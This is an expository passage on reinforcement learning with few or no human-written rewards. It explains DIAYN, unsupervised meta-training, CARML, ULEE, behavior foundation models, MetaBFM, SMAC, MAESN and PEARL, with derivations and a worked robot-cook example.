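The first stage uses DIAYN, an algorithm for finding varied behaviors without rewards, introduced in *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018). It trains a policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ with an extra input $z$, drawn at random at the start of each episode. The policy's behavior for one value of $z$ is called a skill. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from a state which skill brought the agent there.

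DIAYN maximizes

$$\mathcal{F}=I(S;Z)+\mathcal{H}[A\mid S]-I(A;Z\mid S).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. The first term is high when the skill determines which states the agent visits. The last term discourages skills that differ only in their actions. If a robot arm squeezes a cup harder but the cup does not move, an observer sees no difference, so DIAYN should not count it as one. Expanding the terms gives

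$$\mathcal{F}=\mathcal{H}[Z]-\mathcal{H}[Z\mid S]+\mathcal{H}[A\mid S,Z].$$

The first term is largest when all skills are equally likely, so DIAYN draws them uniformly. An earlier method learned the probabilities and soon sampled only a handful of skills. The second term favors skills that are easy to infer from the state. The third favors skills that act as randomly as possible. This pushes skills apart, because a skill that strayed into states another skill visits would be hard to recognize.

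Computing the exact probability of each skill given a state is infeasible, so the discriminator's estimate $D(z\mid s)$ takes its place. This gives a lower bound on the objective, and the policy can maximize it with ordinary RL by using the reward

$$\log D(z\mid s)-\log p(z).$$

With 20 skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator can only guess, $\log 10\approx2.3$ if it gives the right skill a probability of one half, and $\log 20\approx3.0$ if it is certain and right. The average reward thus estimates the logarithm of the effective number of skills, as *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) points out.

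The policy learns to reach states that identify its skill, while the discriminator learns to identify the skill from those states. On the simulated cheetah, DIAYN found skills for running forward and backward at various speeds, doing flips and falling over. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. DIAYN rewards any skill the discriminator can recognize, so falling over can score as well as running.

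### From the discriminator to training tasks

Gupta and colleagues keep the discriminator and throw the skills away. Their full algorithm has four steps:

1. Run DIAYN in the environment without rewards to obtain $D(z\mid s)$.
2. Draw a value of $z$ and define a training task with the reward $r_z(s)=\log D(z\mid s)$.
3. Use MAML to learn starting weights from many such tasks.
4. When a user supplies a reward function for a new task, run ordinary policy-gradient RL from those starting weights.

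Suppose the discriminator gives skill 1 a probability of 0.9 in some state. In that state, the agent gets a reward of about −0.1 in task 1 and −2.3 or less in every other task. The agent never receives $z$, so it has to work out from the rewards which region to go to.

They chose MAML because the user's task will almost certainly differ from the training tasks. MAML's inner loop is ordinary RL and can keep improving on an unfamiliar task, whereas a recurrent network might have learned an update rule that fails on it. MAML can also change every weight, so the agent is not limited to the skills DIAYN found.

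Their reward formula omits DIAYN's $-\log p(z)$, which is the same constant for every skill. This makes no difference if all episodes are equally long. But $\log D$ is never positive, so if falling over ends the episode, an agent can avoid further negative reward by falling, as the ant in the MAML experiments could have done without its bonus. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the constant partly for this reason, and advise that it can be removed in environments where the agent should finish quickly. A person may therefore still need to consider how episodes end, even when the reward is automatic.

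Gupta and colleagues also tested a simpler version that skips DIAYN and uses a discriminator with random weights. The resulting tasks reward the agent for visiting arbitrary regions of the state space.

### How long it takes to find an unknown goal

In their 2020 revision, Gupta and colleagues derive which training tasks are best when nobody knows what users will want. Each new task has a hidden goal state $g$, and the agent earns a reward only if an episode ends there. The agent explores with a fixed policy whose episodes end in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s)$. Once it finds the goal, it ends every later episode there.

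Each exploratory episode succeeds with probability $\rho(g)$, so the expected number of episodes up to the first success is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,\rho(g)\,(1-\rho(g))^{k-1}=\frac{1}{\rho(g)}.$$

If users want goal $g$ with probability $p(g)$, the average search time, which the paper uses as its measure of regret, is

$$\sum_g\frac{p(g)}{\rho(g)}.$$

A designer who knows $p$ can minimize this sum, subject to the probabilities $\rho(g)$ adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one goal to another can't reduce the sum, so $p(g)/\rho(g)^2$ must be the same for every goal. The best exploration policy therefore has $\rho(g)\propto\sqrt{p(g)}$.

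If $p$ is unknown, uniform exploration gives the best worst-case performance. With $N$ possible goals, it takes $N$ episodes on average to find the one the user wants, whichever it is. Any other policy visits some goal with probability below $1/N$, and takes more than $N$ episodes on average if the user wants that goal.

Mutual information provides a way to learn uniform exploration without rewards. For the final state $s_T$ of an episode,

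$$I(s_T;z)=\mathcal{H}[s_T]-\mathcal{H}[s_T\mid z].$$

This is largest when each $z$ leads to exactly one final state and all final states are equally common. Maximizing it therefore produces a uniform distribution of training goals, and the best learner for uniform goals explores uniformly.

### What knowing the goals is worth

Suppose a customer of the robot cook wants one of four dishes, with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The robot does not know which, and each episode ends with the robot serving one dish, which the customer accepts or rejects.

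| Exploration policy | Probability of making each dish | Average number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the true probabilities | 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.0625 | 2.56 |
| Uniform | 0.25 each | 4 |
| Best for the probabilities in reverse order | 0.0625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.5625 | 13.9 |

The customer gives one judgment per episode, so the last column also counts judgments. Compared with uniform exploration, knowing the true probabilities saves 1.44 judgments per new task, while getting their order backward adds almost ten. If a designer's guess can only be exactly right or backward, the designer should use it only when the chance that it is backward is below about 13%. Otherwise, uniform exploration needs fewer judgments on average, and it doesn't require estimating the probabilities.

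Knowing the probabilities is not enough either, because a robot that makes each dish exactly as often as customers want it still needs 4 episodes on average, the same as a robot that knows nothing.

The penalty for a wrong guess is large because the derivation allows only a learner that keeps no record of its failures. If the robot never repeats a rejected dish, trying the dishes from most to least likely takes 1.30 episodes on average, a random order takes 2.5, and the reverse order takes 3.70. Compared with a random order, a wrong guess then adds as many episodes as a right one saves. An agent with memory, such as RL², could learn to search this way, so the choice of training tasks may matter less for it than the formula suggests.

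The derivation also assumes deterministic dynamics that stay the same in the new task, and a reward only at the end of an episode. Gupta and colleagues extend the derivation to tasks that reward one exact sequence of states and actions, which can represent requirements such as avoiding a dangerous area on the way. Uniform exploration still has the best worst case, but the search can be very long. With five actions and ten steps, there are up to 9.8 million sequences, and finding the rewarded one takes that many episodes on average.

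The practical algorithm also differs from the theory. DIAYN uses every state in an episode instead of only the last, and the experiments had 20 or 50 skills, far fewer than the number of states. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that skills of this kind do not include an optimal policy for every reward function, even if the algorithm is asked for more skills, because beyond a certain number it only learns duplicates. They also proved that the average of the skills is the best starting point for adapting to the least favorable reward function, but their proof assumes an idealized form of adaptation that ignores how the agent collects data.

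### Results against hand-designed tasks

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a point moving in a plane, the cheetah and the ant. The point and the ant had to reach goal positions, and the cheetah had to run at given speeds. The results are averages over 20 test tasks and three random seeds.

Meta-training with DIAYN's tasks led to faster learning than starting from scratch in all three environments. It also beat fine-tuning the best DIAYN skill and pretraining with VIME, which rewards an agent for novel experiences. The random discriminator also helped with the point and the ant, but DIAYN generally did better, particularly on complex tasks.

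They then compared the unsupervised version with MAML trained on hand-designed tasks that matched the test tasks. The hand-designed tasks gave a faster start, but the unsupervised version soon caught up on the point and cheetah tasks. On the ant, the hand-designed tasks remained better. When the researchers deliberately trained MAML on hand-designed tasks that did not match the test tasks, it often did worse than the unsupervised version.

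The last result agrees with the dish example, where a wrong prior was worse than none. The researchers chose the mismatch, so we can't infer from it how often designers get the distribution wrong in practice. DIAYN's tasks did not match the test tasks closely either. Many involved jumping or falling, and they missed some of the test goals, but they covered a wide range of positions and speeds, which seems to have helped more than choosing the tasks deliberately.

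The experiments saved hardly any reward writing, though, because one reward template per environment was enough for the hand-designed tasks. The researchers only avoided having to choose a range of goals. A saving on reward functions would show up on a benchmark like Meta-World, where each task has its own reward function, but the experiments did not include one.

### The no-free-lunch objection

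The no-free-lunch theorem is a reason to doubt that training on self-generated tasks could help. Under the theorem, no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. If the training tasks contain no information about what people want, it is hard to see how practicing them could prepare an agent for what people want.

Gupta and colleagues accept this for completely random reward functions. They reply that DIAYN's tasks are not random in that sense, because they depend on the environment's dynamics, which the new task shares. For example, the cheetah has to coordinate its legs whatever speed the user asks for.

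Under the search formula, an untrained agent whose random actions reach a distant goal in one episode out of 100 needs 100 episodes on average to find it. An agent that has learned to reach that goal and three others, each equally often, needs an average of four, even though it has no more information about which goal the user wants.

This answers the objection for tasks where moving around is the hard part. It would not help with the bandit problems that RL² learned to solve, which have no dynamics beyond their payouts. Similarly, the robot cook could learn to open drawers and pour milk without rewards, but it could not learn that people prefer the milk in the cup.

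### CARML: tasks that change as the agent learns

Gupta and colleagues fix the training tasks before meta-training starts. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jabri, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) introduced CARML, which keeps revising the tasks during meta-training. CARML also works from camera images. In that setting, a policy trained with the discriminator alone tends to converge on a few behaviors that are easy to tell apart, and then isn't rewarded for exploring further.

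CARML alternates between two stages. It first sorts the agent's past episodes into clusters of similar images, with a model $q$ that estimates how likely each image is in each cluster. It then trains an RL² agent on one task per cluster, with the reward

$$r_z(s)=\lambda\log q(s\mid z)-\log q(s).$$

The first term rewards images typical of cluster $z$, and the second rewards images that are rare overall. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 balances the two terms. At 0 the objective rewards only novelty, and at 1 it is close to DIAYN's. The new episodes are added to the collection for the next round of clustering.

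In one experiment, the agent moved through a simulated room containing five objects, with a first-person view. The test task was to reach a particular object, with a dense reward based on distance. After four episodes (200 steps) with no change to its weights, the agent succeeded in up to 71% of cases when the room was always the same, and in up to 59% with random rooms and target objects it had not met in training. Ordinary RL needed over 100 times as many rewarded steps to do equally well on a single task.

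At one reward label per second, 200 labels take just over three minutes, while one MAML step on the cheetah takes more than an hour. But a program calculated the distances used as these labels, and few people could reliably estimate such distances from a camera image every second.

The agent sometimes stopped just short of the object, where it could keep collecting the reward for being close. Jabri and colleagues treat this as a case of the no-free-lunch problem, since self-generated tasks will always differ somewhat from users' tasks. Transfer was weaker on a robot arm that had to push an object to a goal. Jabri and colleagues suggest that the arm's camera view offered less visual variety, so the clusters were less related to the object's position.

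### Goals that the agent sets itself

By 2026, unsupervised meta-training had reached the open-source grid worlds of XLand-MiniGrid. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, introduced a method called ULEE, which picks goals that are hard for the agent but not hopeless. For each new environment it does the following:

1. A goal-search policy explores for two episodes, and every 15th state it visits becomes a candidate goal.
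2. A second network predicts how often the agent would still fail at each candidate after several episodes of practice.
3. The program picks at random among candidates with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%.
4. The agent, which has a memory as in RL², practices that goal without being told what it is.

The failure predictor is trained on the results of step 4, and the goal-search policy receives more reward for reaching states that the predictor rates as difficult. Measuring difficulty after practice instead of on the first attempt helped more as the environments got harder.

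Pappalardo trained the agent for five billion steps on a single graphics card, with another 25% for the goal search. The tests used held-out tasks in grids with four or six rooms, where the agent sees only a small area at a time. Within 20 episodes, the agent reached more than twice as many goals as random actions or a DIAYN agent. Its average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes, but in two of the three benchmarks it received no reward on 60% of the tasks.

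Pretraining still helped when human-designed rewards were available for longer training. On a fixed set of 2,048 tasks with up to a billion further steps, ULEE's agent did better than agents trained from scratch or from DIAYN skills. In the two harder benchmarks, agents trained without ULEE left at least 40% of the tasks unsolved, and no method solved 80%.

### What people still supply

A person chooses ULEE's rule for when two states count as the same goal. Pappalardo tried two rules. The "counts" rule compares only how many objects of each kind are in the grid. The "layout" rule compares the agent's position and the exact arrangement of the grid. The table shows average returns on some standard grid tasks after 20 episodes of adaptation.

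| Task | Random actions | DIAYN, counts | DIAYN, layout | ULEE, counts | ULEE, layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door, then pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| The same with the door blocked | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

With the layout rule, ULEE's advantage on the door tasks disappears. In the empty room, averages are higher with the layout rule, although results varied widely between training runs. This is probably because picking up or transforming an object changes the counts, while walking across a room does not. The counts rule also suits XLand-MiniGrid, where many tasks require turning some objects into others. Choosing the counts rule amounted to deciding what kind of change is worth learning to make, even though nobody wrote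 a reward function.

DIAYN involves the same choice. According to *VendiRL* (2025), telling skills apart requires them to reach distinct regions of the feature space, so whoever picks the features decides which differences count. When Eysenbach and colleagues showed the discriminator only the ant's center of mass, the skills became more useful for navigation. With the wrong features, spilling milk in 20 different places could score well as 20 separate skills. The review *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, by default, DIAYN also tries to keep two skills from visiting the same state. It can still find several ways of doing the same thing if the discriminator can tell them apart, as it did when balancing a simulated pendulum upright.

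People also provide the environment, which can contain a lot of information about the eventual tasks. ULEE's training grids came from complete XLand-MiniGrid tasks with only the rewards removed, so they still contained the objects and rules that led to the original goals. The program that generated and scored goals also had access to the whole grid, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but much harder in a real kitchen.

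Human-designed rewards also influenced the choice of settings. Pappalardo chose settings partly by monitoring performance on rewarded training tasks, though not on the held-out ones. Jabri and colleagues acknowledge a similar need for rewards, because CARML's objective may not track performance on the tasks people care about, and someone has to decide when to stop training. A team without any rewarded tasks would have little basis for choosing settings or a stopping point.

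Finally, the user still has to supply a reward for the new task. This is also true of behavior foundation models, another family of methods that pretrain without rewards. Grigsby and colleagues now consider them direct competitors to meta-RL when only the reward function changes. ULEE's test tasks reward only success, so the user has to provide relatively little. A person could supply the reward by confirming each success, at most 30 times over 30 episodes. But for the many tasks on which the agent never succeeded, someone would have to write a more informative reward or show the agent what to do.

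## MetaBFM: rewards for only some of the training tasks

Unsupervised meta-training uses no hand-written rewards, even for training tasks where a person could write a useful one in ten minutes. Grigsby and colleagues propose a compromise called MetaBFM, which learns from rewards in the training tasks that have them and trains without rewards in the rest. Environments are becoming easier to create than rewards, so MetaBFM is meant to let a team train on thousands of environments with only a few reward functions.

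MetaBFM combines meta-RL with a behavior foundation model (BFM), a policy that learns without human rewards. A user later gives the policy labelled examples to specify which reward function it should optimize.

### One policy for every weighting of features

A BFM describes each state $s$ by a vector of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$. Any vector of weights $z$ then defines a reward function,

$$r_z(s)=\phi(s)\cdot z.$$

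During training, a program draws many values of $z$ and computes these rewards itself. The policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ receives $z$ as an input and learns to act well under the matching reward.

To evaluate so many policies at once, most BFMs learn successor features, the discounted sum of the features a policy can expect to meet:

$$\psi(s,a,z)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

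The reward is a weighted sum of features, so the expected return is the same weighted sum of successor features, $\psi\cdot z$. One network can therefore estimate a policy's expected return under any reward of this form.

For a new task, the user supplies states labelled with rewards, and a program picks the weights that reproduce the labels with the smallest squared error:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\sum_i\big(r_i-\phi(s_i)\cdot z\big)^2.$$

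The policy then runs with $z^*$ as its input, without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot RL, although the standard procedure uses about 50,000 labelled states.

### A fit by hand

Suppose the robot cook's BFM has two features. The first is 1 when the soup is hot, and the second is 1 when the soup is in the bowl. A customer labels three states:

| State | Features | Label | Fitted reward |
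|---|---|---|---|
| Hot soup in the pot | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Cold soup in the bowl | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Hot soup in the bowl | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 |

The squared error is $(z_1-2)^2+(z_2+1)^2+(z_1+z_2-4)^2$. Setting its two derivatives to zero gives $2z_1+z_2=6$ and $z_1+2z_2=3$, so $z^*=(3,0)$. Every fitted reward is off by only 1, but the fit no longer captures the customer's preference for soup in a bowl.

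One policy keeps the soup hot in the pot for ten steps, and another serves it after four. Without discounting, their feature sums are (10, 0) and (10, 6). Both score 30 under $z^*$, but they earn 20 and 32 under the customer's own labels. If the customer had labelled the hot soup in the bowl twice, the fit would have been (3.2, 0.2), and serving would have scored higher, 33.2 to 32. So the result depends on which states people label as well as on what they want.

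*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies this problem in real BFMs. Least squares keeps the error small across all states, but it can be inaccurate on the high-reward states that matter most for the policy. To correct this, the paper adjusts $z$ further after the fit.

A third feature that is 1 only for hot soup in the bowl would make the example exact, with $z=(2,-1,3)$. Real BFMs have far more features (between 160 and 256 in MetaBFM), and a network learns them from data about how the environment changes. These features still limit which rewards a user can express, much as the predicates do in XLand. In the tests in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), the performance of methods that took their features from a separate source depended heavily on which features they used, and only one kind worked reliably. Forward-backward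 representations, which learn features and successor features together, did best overall.

A BFM also has a prior over rewards, even though nobody chose a set of training tasks. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that linear features of this kind fit the assumption that users' reward functions come from a Gaussian distribution. In the simplest case, this distribution is white noise, where each state's reward is independent of the others. Few people want a reward function that resembles white noise, but the assumption takes no work to specify.

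### Finding the weights by trial and error

A labelled dataset is easy to produce when a program computes the reward. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) point out in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* that producing one in advance may be impossible when the reward is direct feedback from a user or depends on something like electricity prices. The agent then has to act and observe the rewards it receives, as in meta-RL.

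Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, introduced OpTI-BFM for this purpose. At each step it does the following:

1. It fits $z$ to the rewards so far, with a small penalty on large weights so that a solution always exists. The result is $\hat z=V^{-1}\sum_i\phi(s_i)r_i$, where $V=\lambda I+\sum_i\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.
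2. It searches for the $z$ whose policy maximizes
$$\psi(s,z)\cdot\hat z+c\,\sqrt{\psi(s,z)^\top V^{-1}\psi(s,z)}.$$
3. It takes one action with that policy and observes one reward.

The square root is a bonus for behavior whose features the agent has seldom seen, and $c$ sets its size. With $\lambda=1$, three labels for hot soup in the pot halve the bonus for heating soup and leave the bonus for filling the bowl unchanged. This draws the agent toward the bowl, where it will learn something new about what the customer wants.

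Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM on three simulated walking robots with four reward functions each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched a BFM whose $z$ came from 50,000 labelled states. A variant that requests a label only when it would be informative enough performed equally well on the easier tasks with less than a tenth of the labels. Requesting labels less often takes more episodes, so the person provides fewer labels but waits longer.

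Rupf and colleagues also proved that the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero if the features describe the reward exactly and the successor features are correct. If the features cannot express the reward, some loss may remain however many labels the user provides. Adding equal numbers of labels for each of the three soup states would leave the fit at (3, 0).

### ColorGrid: new rewards or new environments

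Once a BFM can infer $z$ during a few episodes, it can be evaluated on the same tests as a meta-RL agent. Grigsby and colleagues built one such test, ColorGrid. The agent moves around a square grid in which every cell has a hidden reward, and should find the best cell and stay there. It cannot see its true position, because each environment scrambles the cell labels differently, and crossing a border makes the observed position jump elsewhere. The agent therefore has to work out both how the labels are scrambled and which cell is best.

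This makes it possible to vary environments and rewards separately. On a grid with 81 cells and six episodes per task, the meta-RL agent, a version of RL², generalized well only after training on both many environments and many reward functions. Adding more of one did not make up for having too few of the other. The BFM handled new rewards in a single environment without reward labels in training, but its performance collapsed once it was trained in several environments.

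The conditions somewhat favored the BFM because both agents learned from recordings of random behavior, which suits BFMs but hinders meta-RL. On a smaller grid, meta-RL improved substantially when it could collect its own data.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) explains why BFMs fail across environments. Successor features predict where a policy will end up. If the door out of a room is on the left in one layout and on the right in another, a BFM trained on both averages the two futures, and its policy can be poor in each. The paper adds a second network that infers the layout from a short recording without rewards and passes the result to the BFM. With this addition, returns were up to twice as high as the baselines'.

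The same effect appears in a simulated humanoid that Grigsby and colleagues trained to copy recorded human movements. Its tracking error was 117.2 when it trained under normal conditions and 132.7 when it trained with varying wind and gravity. Adding an estimate of the current conditions lowered the error to 121.5.

### How MetaBFM combines the two

MetaBFM adds three things to a BFM.

A sequence model estimates the environment's dynamics from the agent's history, and this estimate becomes part of the state. It learns without rewards or labels, by predicting which action led from one time step to the next and what its own representation of the next time step will be.

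The agent receives an exploration reward for reaching states it has not yet visited in the current trial, and for transitions the sequence model predicted badly. The reward resets every trial, so the agent learns to explore each new task instead of exploring less as training goes on. BFMs need this because they learn poorly from data they collect themselves. Grigsby and colleagues found that, on a standard set of walking tasks, an ordinary BFM did significantly worse when trained on data it gathered itself than on an existing, varied dataset.

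Finally, a second value network $Q_R$ predicts future rewards of the ordinary kind, alongside the BFM's own $Q_{SF}=\psi\cdot z$. Two weights between 0 and 1 control the mixture. The second network learns from

$$(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{explore}}+\beta\,r_{\text{human}},$$

and the policy maximizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{SF}+\alpha\,Q_R.$$

The program draws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at random during training and gives them to the policy as inputs, so a user can choose their values afterward. If a training task has no human reward, the program sets $\beta$ to 0.

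| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Infers $z$ from the rewards it receives and follows the BFM policy |
| 1 | 0 | Explores |
| 1 | 1 | Behaves like a standard meta-RL agent trained on human rewards |

A user can also change the weights during a trial. On a sparse-reward version of ColorGrid, agents that explored first and then switched to $\alpha=0$ did better than the plain BFM policy, which often had no reward to fit.

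Grigsby and colleagues also tried to improve the BFM by training its features to reproduce the human rewards. The features predicted rewards better, but only one of three robots improved on walking tasks. For now, a reward written for training mainly helps with tasks similar to the one it describes.

### Goals and movements missing from training

In the wind task, a point starts at the center of a circle and must reach a hidden goal on the circle's edge while a hidden wind pushes it off course. Training covered winds in all directions but left out every goal in the upper-left quarter. On new goals from the other three quarters, MetaBFM in its meta-RL setting nearly matched an ordinary meta-RL agent. On goals in the upper-left quarter, MetaBFM in its BFM setting did much better than ordinary meta-RL, and it kept improving for more than 20 episodes even though training trials had lasted only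 three.

That helps protect against a badly chosen task distribution, but it doesn't reduce the work of writing rewards, because one formula covers goals anywhere on the circle. The walker experiment is closer to the intended use. Grigsby and colleagues generated 10,000 versions of a two-legged robot with different body shapes, joints, motors and friction, and trained on all of them with a single reward for walking forward. They then tested on six rewards, using bodies that weren't in the training set.

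On walking, the meta-RL setting did about as well as ordinary meta-RL, and the BFM setting did noticeably worse. The meta-RL setting also did well on standing and running, which are close to walking. On walking backward, crouching and walking in a crouch, ordinary meta-RL did not follow the new reward at all, while the BFM setting improved over many episodes.

With standard meta-RL, the team would have had to foresee that someone might want the robot to crouch and write a training reward for crouching. With MetaBFM, they wrote one training reward for 10,000 environments. A user who wants the robot to crouch still has to define crouching, which in the experiment meant a formula with a torso height between 0.6 and 0.9 meters and a margin around that range. Ordinary RL would need the same formula and no walking reward, so MetaBFM reduces the specification work only compared with other meta-RL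 methods.

### Five manipulation tasks it could not learn

The results on ML45, a harder test from Meta-World, are less encouraging. Given hand-written rewards for all 45 training tasks, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-RL on those tasks, but it failed on the five held-out tasks in both the meta-RL and BFM settings.

To find out whether the fit of $z$ or the available behavior was the problem, they added a much simpler task to all 50 environments: moving the gripper to a hidden point. The reward rises steadily as the gripper approaches the point, then jumps once the gripper is within 5 cm. They chose only points near places the agent had visited while exploring, so its training data was certain to contain the necessary movements. Performance kept improving well past the two episodes of a training trial in the BFM setting, but stayed close to chance in the other two settings.

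The contrast suggests that the BFM can find behavior it has already practiced but cannot assemble a new skill from a reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because reaching a point is also far easier than the five held-out tasks, and these results come from a single training run. If this explanation is right, a team that writes fewer rewards has to make sure the agent's exploration covers the behavior users will want. An exploration reward can do this for arm movements over a table, but it is less likely to produce the exact sequence of contacts needed to pull a lever or put an object on a shelf.

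The experiment also relied on human rewards more than MetaBFM requires in principle. To save computation, the researchers started training from recordings of an earlier meta-RL agent that had learned from the 45 rewards for several days. They did not test MetaBFM on Meta-World with, say, rewards for ten environments and none for the other 35, which would have been the most direct test of the idea.

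### When people supply the labels

MetaBFM reduces the number of reward functions that people have to write, or the number of labels they have to provide if they judge behavior by hand. Pong, Nair and colleagues (2021) also address the labeling effort in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*. Their method, SMAC, needs human labels only once, for a fixed set of recordings.

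An agent trained only on recordings learns to infer the task from someone else's behavior, but on a new task it has to infer the task from its own. If a person steered the recorded robot smoothly and the trained robot moves with a slight jitter, the agent may infer the wrong task from its own experience. In a test where an ant had to walk in a given direction, it walked in many directions after seeing recorded data but only up and to the left after seeing its own data.

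SMAC therefore lets the agent practice, and has a model supply the rewards:

1. One network compresses the labelled recordings of a task into a short vector, and another learns to reproduce the rewards from that vector, the state and the action.
2. The agent goes out and collects new episodes without rewards.
3. For each new episode, the program picks a training task and uses the second network to fill in the rewards that this task would have given.
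4. The agent trains on the recordings and the new episodes together.

Pong and colleagues tested this on six groups of simulated tasks, and their agent performed nearly as well as one that received true rewards throughout its practice. In the hardest group, a robot arm pushed buttons, opened drawers and moved objects. The recordings for this group covered 50 tasks, with 50 episodes of 75 steps each, so they required 187,500 labels. Each label only marks whether the robot has succeeded, so a person could watch the 2,500 episodes and note when the robot succeeded, if it did. That would still take several days, but people can reuse the labels in every later training run.

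The reward model was surprisingly poor. Pong and colleagues report an error of about 0.2 on training tasks and 0.25 on test tasks, for rewards that are always −1 or 0. If this is a mean squared error, always predicting −0.5 would also give an error of 0.25. They argue that a wrong label does little harm in meta-RL because it describes a different task from which the agent can still learn to adapt. This may hold as long as the tasks described by the wrong labels resemble real ones.

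In a harder version with eight kinds of behavior, practicing without rewards in the test environments improved performance on new tasks about as much as practicing there with true rewards. More practice in the training environments did not help. Similarly, a robot cook might benefit from practicing alone in the customer's kitchen, if it could do so safely.

SMAC doesn't reduce the number of training tasks for which someone has to define success, and its new tasks come from the same family as the labelled ones. MetaBFM is meant for tasks outside that family, which require more feedback from the user.

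### More labels on the new task

The table shows how many labels the agents received on a new task and how long a person would take to provide them at one per second. The tasks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method and task | Human rewards in training | Labels on a new task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFM with a labelled dataset | None | 50,000 | 14 hours |
| OpTI-BFM, walking robots | None | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
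| MetaBFM, wind, missing goals | One formula | About 1,500 in 20 episodes | 25 minutes |
| MetaBFM, walker, new movements | One function | Up to 7,500 in 30 episodes | 2 hours |
| SMAC, walking robots | Labelled recordings | At most 600 in 3 episodes | 10 minutes |

In all of these experiments, a program computed the labels. A team that can write such a program for each new task loses little by waiting for 30 episodes in a simulator, and avoids writing training rewards for tasks that may never come up. On a real robot, the same 30 episodes wear down the hardware and may break it, and a customer who has to rate every step is unlikely to keep doing so for two hours.

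The labels also need to be informative. If every label so far is 0, the best fit is $z=0$, which encodes no preference. For Meta-World, Grigsby and colleagues kept the dense rewards at their original scale because they expected this to help the fit. MetaBFM therefore doesn't yet show that a user could write a simpler reward for a new task than ordinary RL needs.

Someone also has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The meta-RL setting is better for tasks similar to the training tasks, and the BFM setting is better for other tasks, but a user may not be able to tell which kind a new task is. Grigsby and colleagues suggest using validation tasks to decide, but people would have to write rewards for those too.

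## Cheaper feedback on the new task: sparse rewards, no rewards, demonstrations and preferences

MetaBFM reduces the number of training rewards, but its users may have to label thousands of steps on the new task. A customer of the robot cook would find it much easier to say whether the meal is right, to cook the dish once, or to pick the better of two attempts. Several meta-learning methods can work from feedback this simple. Most of them need richer feedback during training, so the effort they save overall depends on how hard that richer feedback is to provide.

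### Dense rewards in training, sparse rewards afterward

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues, 2018) introduced MAESN, a variant of MAML for tasks where the agent gets no useful reward until it is near the goal. MAML explores by adding random noise to each action, and much of this noise cancels out. An agent that takes 100 steps, each randomly left or right, typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it picks one direction and keeps going, it ends up 100 steps away.

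MAESN therefore gives the policy an extra input $z$ and draws it only once per episode, from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Different values of $z$ produce different behaviors, such as walking to different places. Meta-training has four steps:

1. Give each training task its own $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. All tasks share the policy weights $\theta$.
2. Run several episodes in each task, with a new draw of $z$ for each episode.
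3. In the inner loop, take a policy-gradient step on $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, so that values of $z$ that earned more reward become more likely.
4. In the outer loop, change $\theta$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ to increase the reward after that step, with a penalty that keeps each distribution close to a standard normal one.

On a new task, the agent starts from the standard normal distribution and repeats steps 2 and 3. Its first attempts are whole behaviors that were useful in training.

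The researchers used 100 training tasks in each of three families: pushing one of several blocks to a goal, driving a wheeled robot to a goal, and walking an ant to a goal. The training reward was the negative distance to the goal. On new tasks, the reward was constant until the block came within 0.2 units of the goal, or the robot within 0.8. MAESN learned faster than MAML, RL² and training from scratch in all three families, and it was the only method that adapted effectively with the ant. On block pushing, training from scratch eventually came close to MAESN.

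All the meta-learning methods in this comparison used dense rewards during meta-training. Gupta and colleagues explain that a task too hard to learn from sparse rewards is just as hard during meta-training.

PEARL replaces the gradient step with inference. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, trained a network that turns each transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) into a normal distribution over $z$. Multiplying these distributions gives the agent's current belief about the task. On a new task, the agent does the following:

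1. It draws $z$ from the prior.
2. It acts for a whole episode as if that $z$ described the task.
3. It adds the episode's transitions to its evidence and updates its belief.
4. It draws a new $z$ from the updated belief and tries again.

This is a learned version of Thompson sampling, and the weights stay fixed throughout. In one test, a simulated point had to find a hidden goal on a semicircle and received a reward only within a small radius of it. After training on 100 goals, PEARL started adapting to new ones after five episodes on average. A version that kept a single best guess instead of a distribution could not solve the task.

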